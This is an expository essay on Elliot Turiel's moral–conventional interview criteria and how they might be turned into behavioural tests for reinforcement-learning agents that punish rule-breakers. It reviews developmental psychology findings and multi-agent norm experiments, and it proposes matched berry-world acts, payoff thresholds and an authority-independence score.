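# Turiel's moral–conventional criteria as behavioural tests for learning agents

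## Turiel's interview task and its four criteria

The moral–conventional distinction separates moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, from conventional rules, such as the one against wearing pajamas to school. A school may strictly enforce both, but most people think hitting would be wrong even if the school allowed it, and hardly anyone thinks this about wearing pajamas. Beginning in the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel developed an interview about this distinction that small children can follow. The interviewer describes a misdeed and asks whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it or an authority allowed it, whether it would be wrong in other places and times, how bad it is, and why it is wrong. Psychologists have since asked children and adults in many countries versions of these questions, and philosophers have used the answers in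 arguments about the nature of morality.

The same questions could guide experiments on artificial agents, meaning here programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. In some simulations, these agents also punish one another for breaking rules. An agent may learn to avoid a forbidden act. Much as Turiel found with four-year-olds, an observer who sees only this avoidance cannot tell whether it is due to the punishment, the setting in which the agent learned, or the loss the act would cause someone else.

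### The dispute with Piaget and Kohlberg

When Turiel began his research, the two leading accounts of moral development both denied that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Jean Piaget, who published his research in 1932, thought that morality starts as respect for adults, who are big, powerful and in charge. As Turiel recounts in *The Culture of Morality* (2002), Piaget's young child takes rules as fixed and sides with an adult's order even when it conflicts with fairness. Piaget called this outlook heteronomous. He thought children outgrow it largely by working out what is fair with other children, who are their equals.

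Lawrence Kohlberg, Turiel's teacher, replaced Piaget's sequence with six stages. In the earliest, "wrong" means little more than "likely to bring punishment". In the middle stages, people judge by social roles, law and the need for order. They hold principles of welfare and justice that they can use to criticise their own society's rules only in the last two stages. Kohlberg and Piaget both thought that young children have a single notion of wrongness, from which morality separates with age. Turiel called this the "differentiation" model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he designed his interview to show that this model was mistaken and that moral and conventional judgements are distinct from early on.

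Turiel had not started out with that aim. Nucci and Turiel, in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* (2009), trace the work to a study of the move from Kohlberg's fourth stage to the fifth, when people were supposed to stop confusing morality with convention. Unexpectedly, the study found that learning to separate the two did not explain the move, and that children as young as four already separated them. Larry Nucci notes in *Social Domain Theory* that Kohlberg's group had met anomalies in its long-term data at about the same time, and had tried to accommodate them by rewriting the stage descriptions. Turiel concluded that the theory itself had to change. In his view, children develop moral and conventional knowledge side by side, from different kinds of social experience. He and Nucci reject the suggestion that this makes the distinction inborn, because children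 have a good deal of social experience in their first three or four years.

Turiel needed a way to tell from a child's answers whether the child was making a moral or a conventional judgement. He could not simply ask whether an act was wrong, because children call both moral and conventional violations wrong. So he borrowed from philosophers who had tried to define morality in the previous decades. He took universalizability from R. M. Hare, who treated it as a point about language, that a moral rule may contain no names or definite descriptions. Turiel reinterpreted it as a prediction that someone who judges an act morally wrong here will judge it wrong for anyone in similar circumstances, elsewhere and at other times. He also took Alan Gewirth's idea that moral obligations are categorical, meaning that people cannot escape them by pointing to their own wishes or to an institution's practices.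 If so, a moral wrong should stay wrong when the institution drops its rule. For conventions he relied mainly on John Searle, and expected people to regard them as local and changeable by whoever has the authority to change them.

### One pair of acts through every question

Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, breaks the core of the procedure into four steps: a short story about a misdeed, a question on whether the act was OK, questions about other places and times, and questions about authority. The interviewer never uses the word "moral". Interviewers usually also ask for a reason, and many add a rating of how bad the act was. Two stock examples are a child who pushes another off a swing in order to use it and a child who comes to school in pajamas. The typical answers run like this:

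| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do that? | No | No |
| What if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Still not OK | Then it is OK |
| What about another school, a foreign country, or the time when your grandparents were children? | Not OK there either | It could be OK there |
| How bad is it? | Very bad, as a rule | Usually less bad |
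| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | It is against the rule, and people do not dress that way at school |

Real transcripts can be close to this. In *The Culture of Morality*, Turiel quotes a five-year-old boy on two imaginary schools, one that lets children hit each other and one that lets them take off their clothes on warm days. The boy had earlier called both acts wrong. He rejected the first school's policy because hitting hurts people and makes them unhappy. He accepted the second school's policy and explained why the head could decide: "Because he's the boss, he is in charge of the school." He did not think the head's authority mattered when the policy allowed hitting.

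Studies use the same label for different questions about authority. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, interviewed 70 children who were between about two and a half and four years old at the start. To test authority independence, they asked whether the act would be OK if the teacher did not see it. To test rule independence, they asked about a child whom nobody had ever told that the act was wrong, and to test whether the rule could change, they asked the children to imagine that all the teachers agreed to allow the act. Jambon and Smetana (2017), in *Individual Differences in Prototypical Moral and Conventional Judgments*, showed children a picture of a teacher shrugging and told them that this teacher did not mind. A teacher who does not see an act has not permitted it, and a child who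 cares only about getting caught could answer "OK" when the teacher does not see and "not OK" when the teacher does not mind. Anyone adapting the criterion for an experiment therefore has to choose which situation to reproduce.

Children's deference to authority also depends on what the authority commands. In studies that Turiel reviews, children in the United States and Korea considered another child's order to stop a fight more legitimate than a teacher's permission to continue it. They gave the adult priority on turn-taking and the rules of a game. Nucci and Turiel found limits even to divine authority when they questioned children and adolescents from Amish-Mennonite, Dutch Reform Calvinist and Jewish communities. Most said that rules about the day of worship or head coverings applied only to their own religion and depended on God's word, but they did not say this about stealing. Asked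 what would follow if the Torah told Jews to steal, an eleven-year-old boy replied, "Even if God says it, we know he can't mean it."

### Criterion judgements, reasons and seriousness

Turiel's school sorts participants' answers into kinds and uses them for different purposes. Criterion judgements, which are used to classify a participant's judgement as moral or conventional, are answers about whether the wrongness of an act depends on rules or authority, or holds in other places and times. If a participant calls an act wrong, says that permission would not change this and extends the judgement to other settings, the researcher records a moral judgement. If the participant says the act would not be wrong without the rule and does not extend the judgement to other settings, the researcher records a conventional one. Philosophers call such criteria formal because they put no limit on what a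 moral rule may be about, so by these criteria even a rule about haircuts could be moral.

A justification is the reason the participant gives for a judgement, and its content matters. Turiel expected people to defend moral judgements by appeal to harm, injustice or rights, and conventional ones by appeal to custom, authority, social order or the threat of punishment. Justifications are therefore a separate measure and may not agree with the criterion judgements. Jambon and Smetana remark that preschoolers often cannot give a codable explanation, so researchers who study young children rely mostly on the criterion judgements.

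*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) includes seriousness in its description of the task and lists greater seriousness as part of the typical moral response. Many philosophers know the task in that form. Moral offences do tend to be rated as more serious, but Turiel's own school does not count seriousness as a criterion. Judith Smetana, one of his closest collaborators, has said that how serious an act is has no bearing on whether it is moral or conventional. Stich cites results that show why. Some participants rated wearing pajamas to school as worse than stealing a pencil, although the theft is the moral offence. The place of deserved punishment is less settled. Of the four things the interviewer asks about beyond wrongness, only authority and generality are formal criteria in Turiel's sense.

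### What children answer

Most children respond differently to the two kinds of act by age four, and often earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account calls this an overwhelming victory over Piaget and Kohlberg, which seems right on the narrow question of whether young children treat all rules alike. By 2002 Turiel could count nearly a hundred supporting studies, mostly American but some from India, Korea, Indonesia, Nigeria and Zambia. Yoo and Smetana (2022), in *Distinctions between moral and conventional judgments from early to middle childhood*, pooled 95 effects from 18 studies of 2,707 children and found a moderate difference overall. The difference was larger for the criterion judgements than for judgements of acceptability or deserved punishment, as Turiel's theory predicts, and it grew with age for the criterion judgements.

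Averages like these hide a lot of disagreement among children. Jambon and Smetana interviewed 101 four- to six-year-olds about two moral offences, hitting and stealing food, and two conventional ones, leaving a backpack on the floor and getting up for a snack without asking. Nearly all the children began by calling every one of these acts wrong. When told that the teacher did not mind, 55 percent still rejected the moral act, against 41 percent for the conventional one. When the school simply had no rule, the figures were 56 and 48 percent. So almost half of the children accepted hitting or stealing once the teacher allowed it, a less clear-cut result than the table above suggests. Ratings on a "badness meter", a row of rectangles running from empty to full, separated the two kinds of act more clearly. With the teacher's permission, the moral acts averaged 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2 and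 the conventional acts 0.73. A statistical model that combined the two measures gave a large average difference (0.94 standard deviations), but also real variation between children. The standard finding is therefore reliable for groups, but much less so for diagnosing a single child from a few answers.

Jambon and Smetana also explain why the interviewer needs both kinds of act. A child who thinks that all rules are alike may disapprove of hitting under every condition, just to be safe, and would look moral to a researcher who asked only about hitting. Some studies of adults with psychopathic traits have found this pattern: the participants called both moral and conventional offences wrong even without any rule against them. The difference between the two sets of answers shows whether someone distinguishes moral from conventional rules. An experiment on agents that included only harmful acts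 would likewise fail to detect an agent that treats all rules alike.

Another limit is that the classic pattern is a finding about small, direct and familiar harms. The early researchers worked with children, so they chose offences that children know, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. Kelly and colleagues called these "schoolyard" transgressions and pointed out that researchers went on using them with every kind of participant, including psychopathic murderers in prison. Studies with a wider range of acts have found cases that meet some of the criteria but not others.

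### Moral as opposed to non-moral

"Moral" can mean the opposite of "immoral", which concerns whether a judgement is right, or the opposite of "non-moral", which concerns whether it is a moral judgement at all rather than one of taste, prudence, law or etiquette. The philosopher William Frankena drew this distinction in the 1960s, and Turiel's task uses only the second sense. Suppose one person holds that eating meat is wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, because it harms animals, and another holds that banning meat is wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, because it violates people's rights. Both judgements are moral by Turiel's criteria, but they cannot both be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account warns that writers in this field sometimes confuse the two senses, showing that a judgement is moral and then writing as if they had shown it to be true.

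The criteria may not pick out moral judgements even in the classifying sense. The philosophers Turiel borrowed from never agreed that morality requires universality or independence from authority, and he did not try to settle the question. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris sees circularity in what followed, because Turiel found in children the features that philosophers had led him to expect, and philosophers then cited his findings as evidence for those features. One possible reply is that the features are justified as criteria if they reliably occur together in clear cases of moral judgement and are absent in clear cases of convention, but findings from the wider range of acts have cast doubt on whether they do.

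### From answers to actions

Turiel's interview is entirely verbal. The child listens to a story about someone else, imagines a school with different rules and says what would be OK there, and the answer has no consequences for anyone. An agent trained by reward has a policy, a learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. Language models can answer Turiel's questions, though their answers may not be good evidence, but most reward-trained agents can only act. The experimenter cannot ask such an agent to imagine a school that permits the act, and instead has to build that environment and observe what the agent does in it.

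In the interview, the child judges another person's conduct. The closest equivalent in an agent without language is a sanction, an action that lowers another agent's reward in response to what that agent did. Whether the agent commits the act itself is a separate question, and children's judgements and conduct often differ. Nearly all of Jambon and Smetana's participants called unprovoked hitting wrong, yet children of that age still hit each other. Judgement and aggression were somewhat related in their data. Children whose teachers described them as using aggression to get what they wanted distinguished less between moral and conventional acts, once the researchers controlled for hot-tempered aggression. But Turiel warns that people do not simply transfer their moral judgements into action, and an agent's conduct is no more reliable a guide to its judgement, if it has one.

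The participant also has to learn that the rule is gone. A child hears this in one sentence and can answer the next question on that basis, but an agent without language has to find out from a visible change in its surroundings or by committing the act and going unpunished.

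## Learning agents that punish rule-breakers as the experimental setting

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training agents by reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and may receive a reward, which is a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. Rewards that arrive later count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at once in a shared environment, and which actions increase one agent's reward depends on what the others have learned so far. Taking another agent's food may increase an agent's reward at first but stop doing so once the others have learned to punish it.

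Two experiments led by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are natural starting points for a behavioural version of Turiel's task because their agents can break rules and punish one another. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) cites both as examples of experimental work on how norms emerge among such agents.

### A poisonous berry and a punishing beam

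In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a small two-dimensional world in which agents look for berries. Each population has 12 agents, each with its own neural network that starts with random weights. Eight agents play in each 1,000-step episode. An agent sees only the area around itself, as a coarse image, and can move, turn or fire a beam. Berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. They grow back fast enough that agents hardly compete for them.

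Berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats begin to earn 1 point each instead of 4. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which one lowered its rewards. This is called a credit assignment problem. Discounting makes it worse. At the rate Köster and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, a point lost 100 steps from now counts for only about 0.37 of a point lost now.

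Agents punish each other with the beam. Firing it at another agent takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fires, so normally both lose. Under the marking scheme, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the other agents' view, but not in its own. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removes the mark. The group still loses 20 points each time. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful but ordinary citizens did all the enforcing.

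Each population trained in one of three conditions. In the first, no berry was forbidden. In the "important rule" condition, the marking scheme covered only the poisonous berry. In the "silly rule" condition, it also covered one harmless berry.

### Punishing comes before complying

Agents with a rule against the poison soon spent less time poisoned, while agents without any rule never learned to avoid it. After the early stages of training, groups with the rule also earned more reward in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The punishment helped because it came soon after the act, unlike the effects of the poison.

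The agents learned in a regular order. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they became better at hitting marked ones. They ate fewer forbidden berries only once violations carried a heavy penalty, and punishment then declined because there was less to punish.

Adding the pointless rule sped this up. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared total reward between the two conditions with rules, each with 15 populations. The populations with the extra rule did better in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). The first two differences remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. This advantage was limited to the middle of training, but late in training these populations ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though they had two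 forbidden kinds to avoid instead of one.

To explain this, the researchers propose that chasing and hitting a violator takes the same skill whichever rule the violator broke, while complying requires learning to recognise one particular berry. A second rule would therefore give enforcers more practice, and their better enforcement would teach everyone to avoid the poison. In support of this explanation, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with the poison rule alone (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004) but weak and not significant with both rules (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). Because agents constantly react to one another, these correlations could have other causes, so the researchers also tested single agents in an empty room.

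This explanation raises a problem for anyone adapting Turiel's task. If enforcement carries over so easily from one rule to another, agents may learn to punish whatever the scheme marks as a violation, regardless of the act's effects. They would then treat all rules alike, as Piaget and Kohlberg thought young children did.

Köster and colleagues chose which berries were forbidden and set the reward for punishing themselves. They acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve without such a reward.

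### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed list of violations. Their agents must learn what the group punishes from one another's behaviour. Every agent receives a public record of each time one agent was in range to zap another. The record includes what the first agent saw at the time and whether it fired. Not firing counts as approval.

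From these records each agent trains a classifier, a separate neural network that looks at a single image and estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish in that situation. The agent then receives an internal bonus or penalty for its own punishing:

- +α if it punishes when Ψ is at least 0.5;
- −β if it punishes when Ψ is below 0.5;
- 0 if it does not punish.

In the main experiments, the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern (β) was twice the bonus for punishing in line with it (α). Early in training, the agents zap one another more or less at random. If they happen to zap agents of one colour slightly more often, the classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus encourages more zapping of that colour, and a weak tendency grows into a norm.

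One of the two test environments, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents who can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries of a colour grow faster the more of the field that colour occupies, so the agents can get more berries if the group settles on one colour. Half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which lets the others see who is planting each colour and who is eating without planting. In the other environment, a version of Clean Up, the group must settle on which of two kinds of pollution to clean. When one agent zaps another, the target freezes for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

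In both environments, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than agents without it. They did not zap less, so the gain must have come from when and whom they zapped. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A group's norm therefore depended on accidents early in its history, as human conventions often do.

It is tempting to treat the classifier's output as the agent's criterion judgement, since it concerns another agent's conduct and a researcher can read it off without waiting for the agent to act. But the output is only a forecast of what the group would punish. Vinitsky and colleagues make past sanctions the sole standard of what counts as a transgression. If the group stopped punishing an act and the classifier went on learning, the forecast would change too. A child who reasoned this way would say that hitting is fine in a school where nobody objects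 to it. (The researchers in fact stopped the classifiers' learning partway through training. When they did not, the gains faded, possibly because the networks forgot how to classify behaviour that had disappeared.)

### Neither setting contains a clear moral rule

The poison in the berry world harms only the agent that eats it. Köster and colleagues' "important rule" is therefore a prudential rule, more like a warning against touching a hot stove than a rule against hitting. Comparing it with their arbitrary rule may show something about prudence and convention, but not about morality. Firing at an unmarked agent does directly harm another agent, because the target loses 35 points, but no rule forbids it. The agents stop doing it because the one that fires also loses 20 points.

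Allelopathic Harvest is less straightforward. An agent that plants blue in a mostly red field slows down everyone's food supply, which hurts the others even if nobody punishes the planting. But the planter loses too, and the loss exists only because the group has settled on red. The same act would help a blue group, so it is more like driving on the wrong side of the road. An agent that eats without planting is arguably unfair to the others, though only by failing to help. The act most like hitting is zapping a competitor to get a berry, which agents have a reason to do in this environment. But an agent's colour reflects only planting, cleaning and eating, so its appearance doesn't show afterwards that it has zapped a competitor for a berry.

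A more promising source of harm is Externality Mushrooms, an environment in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test worlds for multi-agent learning. In this environment, what one player eats immediately affects the others. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the eater, a green one gives 2 points divided among all the players, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among everyone except the eater. Only the orange mushroom does damage. Eating it destroys red mushrooms, each with a probability of 0.25, but the eater also loses 0.1 points. A selfish agent therefore has no reason to eat it, and avoiding it is not evidence of concern for others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), which uses the same environment to study agents with built-in concern for others, labels the orange mushroom "negative internality zero externality".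 In the *SocialJax* (2025) version, every agent loses 0.2 points when one eats an orange mushroom. This harms the others directly, but the eater is still harmed too and gains nothing.

In Coins, another game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The game is suitable in that taking the other player's coins is profitable and harms an identifiable victim. But it has only two players, so only the victim can punish. Some of the scripted opponents do retaliate, for example by taking coins of both colours for the next 100 steps. However, the game has no third player to judge the act as a bystander, which is the child's role in Turiel's interview.

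### A matched set of five acts

The simplest remedy is to add new berries to Köster and colleagues' world. One of them would give the eater the usual 4 points and take H points from the nearest other agent. With the marking scheme switched on for some berries and off for others, the full set would be:

| Act | Effect on the eater | Effect on another agent | Marked as a violation? | Closest published version |
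|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a harm rule | +4 | −H | Yes | None |
| Breaking an arbitrary rule | +4 | None | Yes | Harmless forbidden berry, Köster and colleagues |
| Breaking a prudential rule | +4, with a loss later | None | Yes | Poisonous berry, Köster and colleagues |
| Unsanctioned harm | +4 | −H | No | Coins, with two players and other payoffs |
| Neutral act | +4 | None | No | Ordinary berries, Köster and colleagues |

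The set as a whole is a proposal. So is any use of its published parts as a version of Turiel's questions.

Four of the five acts cover every combination of two factors, whether the act harms another agent and whether the scheme marks it, so an experimenter can separate a response to the harm from a response to the mark. The prudential rule is included because an agent might learn to avoid anything with bad consequences, whoever suffers them. An agent that treated the harm rule and the prudential rule alike, but the arbitrary rule differently, would be distinguishing harmful acts from harmless ones but not moral rules from prudential ones.

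The acts should bring the same immediate reward from eating, because otherwise the rule against the less tempting act will seem better respected. They should also be equally common. Köster and colleagues' main result shows how much practice matters, and enforcers might punish harm more reliably only because they encountered it more often. The size of the punishment is easy to equalise, but its probability is not when the enforcers are also learning. An experimenter could use scripted enforcers, or record how often each violation led to punishment and compare only populications with similar rates. The experimenter should also rotate the colours between populations in case some are easier to see.

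Two differences will remain. If an agent lost more than 4 points as soon as it ate the prudential berry, the berry would not be tempting, so the loss has to come later. That makes it harder to learn about than an immediate harm. The harm also has to be visible. Köster and colleagues' agents receive only an image and their own reward, so a bystander cannot tell that a third agent has just lost points. Turiel's interviewer tells the child about the push and shows or describes the victim. In the berry world, the victim would have to flash, slow down or drop something.

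### What a forbidden act is worth

The payoffs give a rough prediction of what the agents should do. Looking only at the immediate consequences, eating a forbidden berry is worth

4 − 35p − wH

where p is the chance that eating it brings a punishment, H is the victim's loss and w is the eater's other-regarding weight, or how much its own reward falls for each point another agent loses.

Köster and colleagues' agents maximise only their own reward, so w is 0 and the value is 4 − 35p, which is negative when p exceeds 4/35, or about 11 percent. The value no longer depends on H, so the harm rule and the arbitrary rule are worth exactly the same to such an agent. Purely selfish agents should therefore show no moral–conventional distinction, which makes them a useful control group. If they do show one, the experimenter should first suspect that the acts were badly matched or that victims were taking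 revenge.

Now suppose that H is 20 and that some agents have a w of 0.3. With a 50 percent chance of punishment, and then with none, the values are:

| Act | Selfish agent, p = 0.5 | Selfish agent, p = 0 | Agent with w = 0.3, p = 0.5 | Agent with w = 0.3, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the harm rule | −13.5 | 4 | −19.5 | −2 |
| Breaking the arbitrary rule | −13.5 | 4 | −13.5 | 4 |

While enforcers are active, both kinds of agent should obey both rules, so an observer could not tell them apart. When punishment stops, the selfish agent should break both rules, while the other should break only the arbitrary one.

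Concern for others also affects punishing, which limits the values an experimenter can choose. Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points but takes 35 from the target, so it is worth 15 − 35w to an agent that gives others' losses a weight of w. If w is above about 0.43, the agent should stop enforcing rules altogether. To refrain from an unpunished harm that takes H points from the victim, it needs a w above 4/H. An agent can both enforce rules and refrain from unpunished harm only if H is greater than about 9.3. If H is 20, w must be between 0.2 and about 0.43.

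The formula doesn't account for the other berries an agent could eat. Berries are plentiful, so an agent that passes one by usually loses only the time it takes to reach another, and a risk of punishment much smaller than 11 percent may be enough to deter it. For the prudential rule, the eater's own later losses must also be subtracted. Poison takes 3 points off each later berry, and even after discounting, a few of these losses outweigh the 4 points gained. Yet without a rule the agents kept eating the poison. The formula calculates what an act is worth, but agents don't always learn that value.

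### Sanctioning and compliance as measures

An agent may leave a forbidden berry alone because of the punishment, the poison or the victim's loss. It may also do so because it wants to comply with whatever norms it infers. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to comply with it, and that designers can build agents with this desire to comply. Such an agent could go on obeying an arbitrary rule after punishment had stopped.

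Sanctioning is closer to what Turiel measured, because it too is a response to somebody else's act. The relevant measure would be the share of each kind of violation that an agent punishes, counting only violations it saw and was in range to punish. The denominator is the number of sanctioning opportunities, as Vinitsky and colleagues define them. Without it, a rule might seem weakly enforced only because violations usually happened out of reach.

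In the current berry world, though, sanctions would be poor evidence of judgement. A marked agent looks the same whichever rule it broke, and hitting it always earns 15 points. An enforcer that arrives after the act cannot know whether there was a victim, and its reward is the same either way. Harm that leaves the offender unmarked would be more informative, provided the enforcer saw it happen. But an enforcer loses 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent, so it may do nothing only to avoid the penalty, whereas a child can call an act wrong without losing anything. A test would need a much smaller penalty, and it would need to compare responses to unmarked harm with responses to neutral acts, since some zaps are always mistakes.

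Compliance is still worth recording, because agents can acquire the two separately. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed newcomers, mostly language models, in communities of scripted agents with a hidden arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A red X appeared on any agent that broke the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests. The models learned mainly from their own violations and much less from watching others. In one case, a model kept a wrong idea of the rule through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it.

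Li and colleagues also trained a small model in different ways and tested it on rules that were not in its training. Without training, it never finished its task while keeping the rule. It still never did so after training to judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule, and it did so only 2.0 percent of the time after training to choose permitted moves. Training on both together raised the rate to 13.7 percent. The study used language models and scored only their own conduct, but the result is a reason not to infer judgement from compliance, or compliance from judgement. NormGym has 50 rules, all deliberately arbitrary, so it cannot test for a moral–conventional distinction either.

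### The closest existing tests

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies Turiel's criteria to agents trained by reward. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) is related theoretical work that defines norms by society-wide patterns of sanctioning. It draws on Turiel for the idea that people regard their most ingrained moral norms as unconditional and other norms as dependent on what people expect. It leaves open whether norms against harm are universal, and it reports no test of this on learning agents. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) uses both moral and conventional transgressions, such as punching a boy in the face and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, but it asked people to compare written evaluations of these acts by humans and by a computer. People preferred the computer's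 evaluations by a wider margin for the moral transgressions, but this finding concerns the quality of writing about moral subjects.

The nearest behavioural test is in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023). Its premise is that someone who helps for moral reasons should keep helping when it requires more sacrifice. The researchers measured how reward-trained agents responded as the sacrifice changed. They had planned to compare helping with a morally irrelevant behaviour but had not yet done so, and they drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. The comparison matters because an agent that keeps helping whatever the sacrifice may just be slow to change any of its behaviour. Jambon and Smetana gave a similar reason for asking children about conventional acts as well as moral ones.

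## Authority independence tested by removing the enforcers

Turiel asks whether an act would still be wrong if nobody in charge forbade it. One way to test this in learning agents is to train them under a harm rule and an arbitrary rule, stop the punishment, and see which rule they keep obeying. However, punishment can stop in several ways, and an agent can keep obeying for reasons unrelated to a victim.

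### Three ways to stop the punishment

In different versions of the interview, the teacher does not see the act, permits it or has no rule against it. In Köster and colleagues' berry world, an experimenter could likewise make three changes separately:

- **Take the enforcers away.** The marking scheme still marks whoever eats a forbidden berry, but nobody is there to fire.
- **Disable the enforcers.** They stay in view and go on chasing marked agents, but their beams do nothing.
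- **Change the marking scheme.** Eating the berry no longer marks the eater. The others can still fire, but they would now lose 20 points by doing so instead of gaining 15. This is the closest analogue of a teacher permitting the act.

Only the last change ends the rule itself. A child who knows that pajamas are against the rules can still believe the rule applies while the teacher is at lunch, so an agent that obeys an arbitrary rule with no enforcer around has not necessarily mistaken a convention for a moral rule. The table shows what four idealised agents should do, assuming each knows what has changed.

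| Change | Selfish agent | Agent that wants to comply with rules in force | Agent that cares about victims | Agent that does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers gone | Breaks both rules | Obeys both | Obeys only the harm rule | Obeys both |
| Enforcers disabled | Breaks both rules | Obeys both | Obeys only the harm rule | Obeys both |
| Marking scheme changed | Breaks both rules | Breaks both | Obeys only the harm rule | Obeys only the harm rule |

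The last column describes the typical child in Turiel's studies. For such an agent, removing the enforcers reveals no difference between the two rules, and only a change in the marking scheme separates them. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* belong in the second of the four agent columns because they comply with the norms they infer although nobody sanctions them.

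Disabling the enforcers is still a useful check on removing them, because an agent whose companions have vanished sees a different scene and may behave differently for that reason alone. Experiments on dogs, which also cannot answer Turiel's questions, show how hard it is to separate the effect of a changed scene from the effect of losing enforcement. *Watched or not* (Mackie, Trehorel and Huber, 2024) describes a study by Call and colleagues in which dogs took forbidden food less often when a person watched them than when the person was busy, had turned around or had left the room. But *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, a study of five dog populations, found that it made no significant difference whether owners had their eyes open or closed (p = 0.778). A dog that reacts to its owner's departure but not to closed eyes may be responding to whether the owner is present,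 not to what the owner can see or do.

The agent also needs some sign of what has changed. Köster and colleagues' agents cannot see their own marks, so they would not see a change in the marking scheme and could discover it only by eating the berry and going unpunished. An experimenter could put up a flag for each forbidden colour and lower it whenever the scheme stops marking that colour. Agents could learn what the flags mean from a few extra arbitrary rules that are switched on and off during training. The flags for the two rules under test would stay up until the test began, so the agents would have to apply what they had learned to a new case.

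*Normative Modules* (2024) is the nearest existing experiment. Its agents, built on language models, tried to work out which institution's classification of acts their community followed. In one condition, the only institution had no authority, and some background agents ignored it. When more of them did so, the agent with the normative module also learned to disobey the institution. Artificial agents can therefore learn whose permission counts. In that condition, however, the researchers varied the number of fruit types and the number of disobedient agents, but not whether an act hurt anyone.

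### How much concern the test requires

The value formula, 4 − 35p − wH, makes a harmless forbidden berry unattractive only when the chance of punishment, p, exceeds about 0.114. The arbitrary rule is therefore protected if one violation in eight is punished, but not if only one in nine is.

For a harm that costs the victim 20 points, the agent should refrain if its other-regarding weight, w, exceeds (4 − 35p)/20. The requirement falls quickly as punishment becomes more likely:

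| Chance of punishment | Smallest w that deters the harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.12 | No concern needed |

A little leftover enforcement therefore makes the test much easier to pass. An agent with a w of 0.15 would commit the harm if it were sure it would go unpunished, but a 5 percent chance of punishment would stop it, so it would wrongly pass. The experimenter has to end the punishment completely, not just reduce the number of enforcers.

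With no punishment at all, a selfish agent should commit every harm that gains it points, however much the victim loses. For other agents, a single kind of berry shows only whether w is above or below 0.2. The experimenter could estimate w more closely by gradually making the berry more valuable. An agent with a w of 0.3 should refuse to take 20 points from somebody else until the berry is worth more than 6 points to itself, so the berry's value when the agent gives in, divided by 20, is an estimate of w. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its own and others' points has no absolute prohibitions and will do any harm for a large enough berry, so passing the test shows only that its restraint doesn't depend on punishment.

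These thresholds fall when other berries are close by. Suppose an agent normally eats a berry every five steps, earning 0.8 points per step, and has to take one extra step to go around the forbidden one. It then gives up about 0.8 points by refusing, instead of 4. A w of just over 0.04 is enough to prevent the harm, and a punishment risk of about 2.3 percent is enough to make the agent follow the arbitrary rule. The same agent could pass where berries are plentiful and fail where they are scarce, so the supply of other berries has to stay the same before and after enforcement ends.

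### A score for authority independence

The raw measure is avoidance, the share of encounters with a berry in which the agent leaves it alone. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* used a similar measure with children aged four and a half, who spent eight minutes alone with attractive objects that a parent had told them not to touch. The researchers recorded touches in five-second intervals and divided the total by the number of intervals the child spent in the room. There was only one rule, so the result measures obedience without a supervisor, not whether the child distinguishes kinds of rule.

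For each rule, an authority-independence score could be

S = (A_off − A_0) / (A_on − A_0)

where A_on is avoidance with enforcement, A_off is avoidance without it, and A_0 is a baseline from agents that never had the rule. A score of 1 means that all the avoidance survived, and 0 means that none did. The baseline is needed because agents overlook some berries and may find some colours harder to see.

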